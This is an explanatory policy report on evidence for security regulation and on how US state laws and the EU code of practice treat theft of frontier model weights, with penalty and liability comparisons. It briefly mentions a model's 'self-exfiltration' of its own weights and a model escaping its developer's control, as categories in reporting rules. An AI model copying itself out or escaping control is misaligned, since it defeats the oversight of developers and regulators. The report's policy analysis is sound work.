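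State data breach notification laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average, according to the published study by Romanosky and colleagues. A draft estimated 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. A still earlier version, covering 2002 to 2007, found a reduction of about 2%, according to Schneier in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The effect therefore looks real but small, and its estimated size varies with the data and method.

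The complaints covered identity theft of every kind, including stolen wallets and post. In one survey the researchers cite, about 35% of identity fraud involved information that businesses controlled. If the laws affected only that part, a 5.7% fall in the total would mean a fall of about 16% in theft caused by breaches. But the complaints came from victims, and a new law might make people more likely to complain. The researchers tried to adjust for this by counting newspaper mentions of identity theft, and they still found a fall.

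It is less clear that the firms had improved their security. A notified customer can freeze a credit report or close an account, which prevents identity theft even if the firm changes nothing. In the draft, the effect showed up about a year after a law took effect, but there was no clear effect at six or 18 months. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that the notices may have made consumers more careful for a while. They also found no extra benefit from stricter laws, which you might expect to see if firms were responding to legal pressure. (Some of the penalties were tiny. Arizona's maximum was $10,000.)

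*Cybersecurity*, published in 2025 by the French privacy regulator CNIL, estimated that the GDPR had prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion of losses from identity theft. CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has an interest in finding that the regulation works. The estimate also appears to come from applying percentages from American research on notification laws to European losses. If so, it adds little independent evidence.

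### Hospitals that chose to invest

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) studied security more directly, comparing organisations that bought security products before any breach with those that bought them afterwards. It followed 2,386 American healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009 and used a statistical model to estimate how quickly they suffered a security failure, adjusting for their size and type.

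In a version of the model that uses the products' estimated costs, each extra unit of investment made before a breach was associated with a 4% lower rate of failure. Investment made after a breach had almost no effect. Under legal pressure, the benefit of each unit of early investment fell from 4% to about 1%. A plausible explanation, given in a Temple University reading summary, is that organisations under a mandate may try to satisfy it instead of working out which threats they face.

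The same table also contains a result that favours regulation. Among organisations that had made no such investments, those under a law had a failure rate about 79% lower than the others. The law might have improved things that the researchers didn't count as investment, such as training or record-keeping. The states with laws may also have differed in other ways. The finding that investments helped less under a law is only borderline significant, and organisations that buy security early may be better run in general, so neither result is strong evidence.

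Other researchers have found that buying more security products doesn't reliably reduce breaches. Angst and colleagues found that hospitals with more security systems did not have fewer breaches, according to Security Magazine's *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018). *Where is IT in Information Security?* followed 260 listed American firms for eight years and reached a similar conclusion about firms that invest in security measures without making their staff more aware of security.

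### Customers, investors and privacy fines

Notification laws are supposed to work partly by driving customers away from careless firms. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this with Home Depot, an American home improvement chain that lost 56 million card numbers in a breach revealed by a journalist in September 2014. The study used debit card sales from 302 of the chain's stores over 20 weeks. The researchers reasoned that angry customers could easily switch to Lowe's, the chain's main rival, if it had a branch within three miles of their Home Depot store, but would probably stay if it didn't.

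Sales at the 188 stores near a Lowe's did not fall relative to sales at the other 114. But the estimate is so imprecise that the study could have missed a relative fall of as much as 16%. The estimate for store visits is more precise and rules out a relative fall of more than about 5%. The sales data cover only one bank's customers, and the comparison would not detect a loss that affected both groups of stores equally.

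Breaches usually cost shareholders little. One early study found that share prices fell by an average of 0.6% on the day of disclosure but soon recovered. CNIL (2025) describes the falls as generally small, though occasionally severe. The owner of TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach involving more than 47 million customer records, and a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%. One study that Romanosky and colleagues cite found a significant fall only when outsiders had gained access to confidential information, which would include a developer's weights.

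Motoki and Pinto studied 1,013 American firms after the GDPR took effect and compared those it covered with those it didn't. The covered firms invested more in data protection, and their lower breach risk was equivalent to about ten fewer breaches a year, or roughly one per hundred firms, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds GDPR reduced value but increased cybersecurity*. The law also reduced their market value by between 0.6% and 1.1%, which suggests that complying was expensive.

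When a firm covered by the rules announced a breach, its shares fell by up to 5.3% more over five days than those of a firm that wasn't covered. The researchers think investors expected fines and litigation. This is probably the best evidence that fines can both raise security spending and reduce breaches. But according to the University of East Anglia, the share-price study used only 62 breaches, so a few unusual cases could have changed the result. The researchers could also count only breaches that became public.

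Research on individual fines provides less evidence about security. *High-Profile GDPR Fines and Their Financial Impact on Listed Firms* (Pulcini, 2026) examined share prices around privacy fines of more than €1 million and found that some companies were much more resilient than others. A fall in the share price gives managers a reason to improve security, but it doesn't show whether they did. A better study would measure fined firms' defences over several years.

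### Hospitals under inspection

Studies of breaches depend on firms noticing and reporting them. Inspectors can look at the defences directly, and their findings have often been discouraging.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires American hospitals, insurers and their suppliers to protect patients' records. Its security rule has applied to most of them since 2005. More than ten years later, in 2016 and 2017, the health department's Office for Civil Rights audited 166 healthcare providers and insurers and 41 suppliers. Only 14% of the providers and insurers had substantially done the risk analysis that the rule requires, which is meant to be the starting point for everything else.

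The office's number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point it had only 60, according to Mitch and colleagues. Over the same period, reports of breaches affecting at least 500 people rose from about 200 a year to more than 700.

The audits also covered only eight of HIPAA's 180 requirements, the health department's inspector general found in 2024. Two of the eight concerned security management and none concerned physical or technical safeguards, so a hospital could have passed without anyone testing whether an intruder could get in.

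Penalties are rare too. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) reports penalties under HIPAA and the GDPR per 10,000 organisations because percentages would be too small to read easily. Hospital managers can therefore give the maximum penalty little weight.

### Contractors who certified themselves

Since the end of 2017, the Pentagon has required American defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified designs and plans to meet 110 security requirements. For years it mostly relied on self-attestation, meaning that firms stated they met the requirements and nobody outside the firm checked.

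In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined a small group of these contractors. They had not consistently used multifactor authentication or strong passwords, and they had left known vulnerabilities unfixed. Their contracts required them to have these basic protections, which belong at SL1 or SL2. The group wasn't a random sample, so we can't use it to estimate a failure rate for the whole industry.

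In a later case, the gap was 246 points. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. The claims were brought under a law against defrauding the government, which applied because MORSECORP had been paid under contracts that required the security measures.

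The Pentagon has since created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, to check contractors' security before awarding them contracts. Level 1 covers basic information and still relies on self-assessment. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements, and many contractors at this level will need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor every three years. Level 3 adds protections against the most capable attackers, and government staff do the assessment. A senior official at each company must also confirm compliance every year.

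| Phase | Planned start | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Contractors assess themselves at levels 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Outside assessors check many contractors at level 2 |
| 3 | 10 November 2027 | Government assessors check contractors at level 3 |
| 4 | 10 November 2028 | The requirements apply to all relevant contracts |

On this schedule, the programme entered its second phase in November 2026, nearly nine years after the original deadline for the 110 requirements. It is much too early to know whether the contractors lose less information as a result. A shortage of assessors could also delay the programme. Mitch and colleagues describe this problem in FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, where delays led some federal agencies to use unapproved services.

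### Scanners that missed known flaws

Outside checks can also fail. The payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS, requires many online shops to hire an approved company to scan their systems for weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by the computer scientists Rahaman, Wang and Yao, who built an online shop with known security flaws and had six approved scanners examine it.

None of the six fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and they issued certificates even though serious flaws remained. The researchers then checked 1,203 real shopping sites with a simple tool they had built and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have made the site fail.

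The shops choose and pay the scanning companies, so a scanner that fails too many customers may lose them to a more lenient one. That may explain some of the missed flaws, though others may reflect poor software. CMMC has a similar weakness because contractors choose and pay their assessors. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning the assessors itself, or by testing them on a system with known flaws, as the researchers did.

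### Why cause is hard to establish

A rule can reduce breaches while increasing the number that firms discover. Suppose firms in an industry have 100 breaches a year and discover 30 of them. A new rule reduces breaches to 80 but also requires better monitoring, so firms now discover half of them, and the recorded count rises from 30 to 40.

Something similar may be happening in Europe. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026) found that breach notifications had risen by 22% in a year, from 363 to 443 a day. The law firm says the likely reasons include new reporting requirements, geopolitical tension and new tools for attackers. Ireland did not follow this trend in 2025, but Irish Tech News quotes a suggestion that Irish businesses had become more reluctant to report breaches, rather than more secure.

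A firm with weak security may not be able to tell that someone has broken in, as the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) points out, so the least secure firms can appear to be the most secure. Counts of identity theft are less affected by this, because victims can complain whether or not the firm knows about the breach. Romanosky and colleagues counted identity thefts instead of breaches for a different reason. When a law forces firms to disclose breaches, more of them enter the statistics, so breaches seem to increase.

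Comparing regulated sectors with unregulated ones has a different problem, which is that governments tend to regulate banks, hospitals and power companies because attackers are interested in them. Hospitals could therefore suffer more breaches than furniture makers even if HIPAA worked. Comparisons within a sector can also mislead. A breach often leads a firm to spend more on security, so a later survey would find high spending at breached firms and might make the spending look harmful.

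Laws also tend to change several things at once. The GDPR's large fines and its duty to report breaches took effect on the same day, and *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) concludes that it would be difficult to separate their effects. Mitch and colleagues compared American security regimes in sectors from nuclear power to payment cards, but could not say which worked best because there was too little public data on how secure the firms were.

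A regulator could produce better evidence by inspecting a random half of the firms it supervises in the first year and the rest in the second, and having testers try to break into both groups before the second round of inspections began. A study by Zhuang and colleagues, cited by Hydari and colleagues, gives some reason to expect a difference between the groups. It found that firms improved their security after learning about their own vulnerabilities.

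### Evidence for a few files and a state attacker

The findings about inspection probably apply best to model weights, because they concern how firms behave when nobody checks. A developer that rates its own security faces much the same temptation as MORSECORP did, and outsiders know even less about its systems. Checking developers should be easier in some ways than checking compliance with HIPAA, which covers hundreds of thousands of organisations, each with records spread across many computers. There are only a few frontier developers, and an inspector could try to trace every copy of a model's weights.

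Defence contractors are the closest comparison to AI developers because both hold secrets that foreign states want. The Washington Post reported that in early 2018, hackers working for the Chinese government took 614 gigabytes from a US Navy contractor, including plans for a new anti-ship missile. A large model's weights might occupy two terabytes, more than three times as much. The contractor had kept the stolen material on an unclassified network. This theft alone doesn't show that an outside assessment would have stopped the hackers, but the Pentagon's later findings suggest that some contractors made such thefts easier than they needed to be.

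The research on notification laws is much less useful here. If the laws worked mainly because customers froze their credit, that benefit would not carry over to weights, since nobody can make a stolen model useless by closing an account. The hospital studies are also a poor guide to state attackers. Many hospital breaches involve lost laptops, careless staff or criminals looking for an easy target, which modest security improvements can prevent. An intelligence service that wants one particular model won't move on to an easier target unless that target has a model just as good.

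Security spending might even attract such attackers. Hydari and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which security investment reduced breaches at firms with little digital technology but increased them at highly digital ones. The proposed explanation is that sophisticated hackers treat the spending as a hint about where the valuable data is. This seems less likely to matter for frontier developers, whose weights are already widely known to be valuable. Their spending could still reveal which systems hold the weights, so a regulator should be careful about how much detail it publishes about that spending.

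If shares in a developer worth $500 billion fell by 5.3% after a theft, its shareholders would lose $26.5 billion, far more than the $900 million fine in the earlier example. But the shares would fall only if investors learned of the theft and expected it to be expensive, which they might not if the thief were a foreign intelligence service.

Counting thefts would be a very slow way to find out whether a rule for securing weights worked. Suppose there are five developers, and each faces the remaining risk from the invented example as a yearly chance of theft, 3.2% with the smaller security budget or 1% with the larger one. The chance of no theft in ten years is then 20% with the smaller budget and 60% with the larger. If only half of all thefts come to light, the chances of no known theft in that time are about 45% and 78%. A regulator who knew of no thefts after ten years would therefore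 still not know whether the developers had spent enough.

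## What do current laws demand of frontier developers, and what does a lapse cost?

Three American states have passed laws about frontier AI, but as of December 2026 only California's is in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's takes effect the same day, but its main duties don't apply until 2028. The European Union's AI Act already covers the most capable models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. All four laws address the security of model weights in some way, but none sets a security level that developers must reach.

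### Who the state laws cover

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its duty concerning model weights applies only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in these states as well as in the rest of the country.

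The revenue threshold leaves out a company that has raised billions from investors and trained a powerful model but sold very little, even though its weights could be just as dangerous if stolen. The company would still have to report serious incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers.

### A promise about weights

Each law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. New York requires the developer to describe these practices "in detail".

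The developer chooses its own security practices. A developer that promises SL2 and delivers it complies, while one that promises SL4 but delivers only SL3 breaks the law, even though its weights are safer. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend a modest or vague promise. These laws would allow Anthropic's statement in August that some insiders and state attackers were "out of scope" for its safeguards. A developer can also weaken its promise later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

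Publication might still encourage better security, because rivals, journalists and customers can compare developers' promises. But a developer may redact details that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets, and those include much of what matters about weight security. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

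Under these laws, a state attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't follow its own framework, or that makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A developer that inflated its security rating, as the defence contractor MORSECORP did, could therefore face a penalty even without a theft.

None of the three laws defines "unreleased". The most natural reading is that weights remain unreleased until the developer publishes them for download, so the duty covers a model that customers can use only through the developer's servers. But the laws also require a developer to publish a model's "release date" when it first makes the model available to outsiders, and a developer could argue that the duty ends on that date. If a court agreed, the duty would end just as the developer was copying the weights onto many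 more servers to meet demand.

The laws don't specifically address protecting training data from theft or tampering, so a developer that loses a private dataset has to rely on other laws.

### A theft that nobody has to report

All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Stealing or altering a frontier model's weights, or gaining unauthorised access to them, counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

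Some thefts might qualify under another category, which covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count as property damage. If a gang used stolen weights to defraud pensioners of $900 million, the developer would probably have nothing to report under either category.

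Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a developer's weights in March 2027 and the developer finds out in April. In October, someone uses the stolen model to plan an attack that injures several people. The developer does not have to report the theft to the states in April. Its duty to report begins in October at the earliest, and only if it learns of the attack and connects it with the stolen copy. It then has 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Governments therefore lose six months that they might have used to prepare.

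Each law also has a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but its use is limited because it applies only to a "critical safety incident". A theft of weights qualifies as one only if it has already hurt someone or falls into another of the law's categories.

The injury condition was added later. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of that law under which unauthorised access to weights was an example of a reportable event. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late changes to SB 53 narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

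There are arguments for a narrow reporting duty. A rule covering every unauthorised access could overwhelm a small state office with reports about employees who opened files by mistake, and a collection of reports on successful break-ins would itself attract spies. But a state could avoid most of the trivial reports by requiring developers to report only when someone has copied the weights or probably has.

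California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information every year, starting in January 2027, about the incidents it reviews. New York's first report is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Readers can infer very little if these reports mention no thefts of weights, because most thefts would not have to appear in them.

### Who checks

Under this law, California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, and the attorney general can sue. The state has no inspectors for the law. The framework has to describe how the developer uses outside experts to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require an independent audit.

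The attorney general will therefore depend heavily on employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report that their employer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, provided they reasonably believe it. The act lists the "storage" of a model among the possible sources of that risk, so a security engineer who reports evidence of badly guarded weights might be protected on either ground. If the engineer shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

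California's whistleblower rules also count a theft of weights that causes only property damage as a critical safety incident. This may protect more employees, but it doesn't widen the developer's duty to report. Illinois protects similar staff without the wider definition, and RAISE has no whistleblower section.

New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, which issued the state's cybersecurity rule for banks and insurers. Large developers must each pay a proportionate share of the office's costs. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names their main owners and contacts. This filing is a form of registration, but RAISE doesn't expressly allow the office to suspend a developer for weak security.

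The office can, however, write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It might use this power to require reports of thefts that have injured nobody, although developers could object that the legislature deliberately left those out. Pozza, Scott and White list this rulemaking power and the 72-hour deadline among the features of the New York law. The state adopted the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so there are no enforcement cases to show how the office will act.

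Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says it is the only one of the three laws to require annual independent audits. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor with access to people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the audit's result.

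The auditor can read the unredacted framework, though the developer can insist that this happen on the developer's premises and that the auditor take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit could catch a developer that promises isolated storage but leaves weights on laptops, though not one that never promised isolated storage. The auditor checks compliance and doesn't judge whether the developer's chosen practices would stop a capable attacker. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as online shops do with the scanning companies that missed known flaws. The ban on payment by result removes the crudest form of this conflict of interest, but an auditor may still want to be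 hired again.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 | Published July 2025; enforcement of the AI Act's rules from August 2026 |
| Duty about weights | Publish and follow own practices for unreleased weights | The same, described in detail | The same as California | Set a security goal and show how the protections meet it |
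| Report of a theft | Only if someone is hurt, within 15 days | Only if someone is hurt, within 72 hours | Only if someone is hurt, within 72 hours | Within five days, with no injury needed |
| Outside check | None required | None required, but a new office can write rules | Annual independent audit | Reports to the EU's AI Office |

*The table leaves out the wider catastrophic-risk category, which could make some other thefts reportable in the three states.*

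### Europe's security goal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Because "adequate" is vague, the Commission published a code of practice with more detail.

A developer that signs the code commits to protecting its models against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft until it publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. Defining the end point this way avoids the American confusion over the term "unreleased". Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the main commitments.

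The commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. As open models such as Kimi K3 improve, it will stop covering older closed models. That seems sensible, since a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But a closed model could be weaker overall and still be better at finding software flaws.

The code requires a developer to set a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, non-state outsiders, and any other attackers the developer expects given its models' capabilities. Defending against the first two groups corresponds roughly to SL3. The code doesn't expressly require protection from foreign intelligence services, but developers that recruit from the CIA to resist state espionage would struggle to argue that they don't expect such attackers.

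The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) requires developers to report how each model's protections meet the code's security goal. The report must also compare those protections with relevant standards or guidance, such as RAND's study of weight security. A developer that replaces one of the code's listed protections must explain why the substitute works as well. The report must also include any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows.

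The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires. The developer must normally provide it by the time it puts the model on the market, and must generally update it every six months for its most capable models. The weights may exist for months before the first report arrives, so someone could steal them before the AI Office reads about their security.

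The code also requires the company's board to monitor whether those managing the risks have enough staff, money and computing power. This is close to overseeing the security budget, though the developer decides how much to spend.

A signatory must send an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", within five days of learning that its model was involved. ("Self-exfiltration" means that the model copies itself out.) A reasonably likely suspicion is enough to require a report, even if nobody was hurt. The signatory must then report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. In the hypothetical theft of March 2027, the AI Office would know by late April or early May, while the American states might not be told until October.

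### What signing the code changes

The code is voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can use other means to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still provide adequate cybersecurity and find its own way to demonstrate it.

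The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law, but signing does give the developer and the regulator a common list of measures to discuss. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety and security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thinks it may influence practice elsewhere.

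Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model and order a recall. It can therefore ask how a developer stores its weights even if no theft has occurred. A developer that breaks the rules or fails to answer a formal request for information can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

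A recall could cost more than a fine. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and a fifth of it comes from Europe. Taking all its models off the European market for six months would cost about $2 billion in sales, while the maximum fine would be $600 million. A recall after a theft wouldn't retrieve the weights, and it would punish blameless European customers. The threat of a recall is more useful before a theft, against a developer that refuses to install a missing safeguard.

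### Personal data

The GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. Training data often contains names, messages and other information about identifiable people, so this duty applies even to text scraped from public websites. A private dataset of customers' conversations would deserve stronger protection, because its theft could do the customers more harm. Developers must also choose suppliers that can protect the data.

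Model weights may contain personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators have to assess case by case how likely it is that someone could extract information about people from the model. If extraction is likely enough, a theft of the weights could also be a personal data breach that the developer has to report.

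That would make privacy law an indirect and awkward way to regulate weight security. The regulator would focus on whether a thief could recover somebody's address from the model, when the larger danger might be that the model could help someone make a weapon. A developer that removed personal details from its training data would reduce its exposure under the GDPR without making the weights any harder to steal.

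### Investors

Listed American companies must also tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, adopted rules requiring companies to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They can't put off that decision unreasonably. The US attorney general can delay the disclosure if making the incident public would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Companies must also describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risks.

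These rules cover listed companies that own AI developers, such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Private companies don't have to file the same reports. Anthropic's warning to investors about job applicants with false identities is the kind of disclosure companies make when they prepare to list.

Materiality depends on what matters to investors, not on harm to others. A very large company might therefore argue that it didn't have to disclose the theft of a model by an intelligence service that then used it quietly. Investors might well disagree, since the theft of one prized asset suggests that others could be stolen too.

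The SEC's fines can be modest. In October 2024 it announced settlements of between $990,000 and $4 million each with four companies that it accused of playing down their exposure to a Russian hacking campaign. Shareholders' lawsuits may worry managers more, especially if the share price falls after the news comes out.

### The penalties beside a developer's revenue

OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The figure is unaudited and projects recent sales over a whole year, so a fast-growing company's actual revenue for the year is usually lower. The table shows how long a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would take to bring in revenue equal to each penalty.

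| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of $20 billion (unaudited) | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, each violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, no disclosure statement for a year | $365,000, at $1,000 a day | 0.002% | 10 minutes |
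| EU AI Act | $600 million, at 3% of turnover | 3% | 11 days |
| GDPR | $800 million, at 4% of turnover | 4% | 15 days |

The table omits the SEC because SEC penalties have no simple ceiling tied to revenue. The GDPR row shows the higher of that law's two ceilings, which applies to breaches of its basic principles, including the principle that personal data must be secure. The maximum for breaking only the more specific security duty is 2% of revenue.

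OpenAI's revenue has probably grown a great deal since 2025. Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), citing unnamed sources, that the annual run rate was close to $70 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would earn California's maximum penalty in less than eight minutes. The European maximums would rise with its turnover, but the American ones would not change.

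A developer that hid a single incident could break all three state laws at once and face combined penalties of up to $3 million for a first violation in each state. Later violations could cost up to $7 million each time, about three hours of revenue at $20 billion a year. None of the laws specifies how to count violations when a developer neglects its own framework for months. If a court treated each day as a separate violation, the total would soon become serious, but the states wrote daily penalties only for missing or false disclosure statements, which suggests they didn't intend them elsewhere.

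The maximum American fines used to be higher. The California State Assembly's analysis describes a cut in SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York also cut its maximums by 90%. A first violation there will cost at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. The old figures would have made little difference to weight security. Even if a $30 million fine were certain to follow a theft, it would raise the best budget in the earlier invented example by only about half a million dollars.

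People harmed by a stolen model can't use these state laws to recover their losses. In California only the attorney general can seek the penalties, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. Victims could still try suing under negligence law, which the statutes don't change. New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else, presumably including the thief, was responsible for the harm.

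For a large developer, the publicity from a lawsuit probably matters more than the size of the American penalties. The maximum European penalty is large enough to concern a board, but it is a poor guide to what a company will pay, as the British Airways case showed.

### Washington and the states

The federal government could weaken or replace the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Pozza and colleagues think New York's separate standard is in tension with the administration's policy.

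California's SB 53 gives way to federal law where Congress has overridden it, and to a federal contract where the two strictly conflict. All three states can accept federal incident reporting in place of their own if the federal rules are at least as strict. Illinois also requires the federal scheme to include comparable independent audits.

In September 2026 the White House chose a voluntary approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company that ignores it owes no fine. The FTC could still act against a company that misleads the public about what it has done, since that is a deceptive business practice. For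 a first deception the FTC can usually obtain only an order, and it can seek large penalties only if the company then breaks that order.

Congress has considered a much tougher law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. A developer that deployed a model without doing so would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Unlike the state fines, this penalty would keep growing until the developer complied. Over a year it would total at least $365 million, or 1.8% of $20 billion in revenue.

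The bill is mainly about testing, so it would not protect weights the way the defence department's rules protect contractors' secrets. It would also let the department ask for the weights. That could help government experts examine a model, but it would create another copy to guard, which the developer's security spending would not protect.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then expires, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

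## What could replace capital requirements for firms with no solvency regulator?

APRA could raise Medibank's capital requirement because Medibank already had one. No law sets minimum capital for an AI developer, so a regulator has no requirement to raise. Developers also don't usually need a licence to operate, so a regulator can't threaten to revoke one, as it can with a bank.

### Why an add-on doesn't transfer

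Capital rules mainly protect people who have a contract with the firm, such as depositors and policyholders. A theft of model weights would mostly harm third parties, and extra capital at the developer would help them only if they could sue and win.

In *Minimum Asset Requirements And Compulsory Liability Insurances*, the economist Steven Shavell (2002) concluded that rules making firms hold a minimum amount of assets are desirable only when the victims are not the firm's customers. Customers who know about a risk can pay less or buy elsewhere, which gives the firm a reason to be careful. (Banks are a special case, because depositors usually can't tell how risky a bank is.) Someone harmed with stolen weights never had the chance to choose a more careful developer, so on this argument developers are better candidates for such a rule than most firms.

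Deciding which firms to cover is fairly easy. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest regulating whole companies instead of individual models, as American law often does in finance and insurance. Their rule might cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier. A spending threshold would cover well-funded companies with little revenue, which the state laws leave out. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say what the covered firms should have to do.

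### Developers that couldn't pay

Google and Meta can pay for their AI work out of advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on outside investors. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion by June 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, but a valuation like that rests mostly on expected profits. It could collapse after a theft that wiped out the company's lead and brought lawsuits, so a developer with a high valuation might still be unable to pay victims.

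*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that a firm or person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because that is all a court can take. They will take too few precautions, and may take up an activity that is too dangerous to be worthwhile. Shavell gives the example of a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. They also have less reason to buy insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

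### Liability for harm done with stolen weights

Lawmakers could make developers pay for the harm a thief does with their weights, either regardless of how careful the developer was (strict liability) or only if it failed to take reasonable care (negligence).

In the earlier invented example, a theft costs the developer $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion, and the best security budget for society is $450 million. The table assumes that victims always sue successfully and that courts treat $450 million of security as reasonable care.

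| The most the developer can lose, including its own $5 billion | Best budget under strict liability | Best budget under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $174 million | $174 million |
| $20 billion | $266 million | $450 million |
| $50 billion or more | $450 million | $450 million |

A developer with $20 billion to lose spends much more under the negligence rule, because spending the full $450 million frees it from liability. Under strict liability, the same spending would only make a lawsuit less likely. Shavell proves the general version of this result. But the result depends on courts setting the right standard, and a court that looked at what other developers do might accept SL3.

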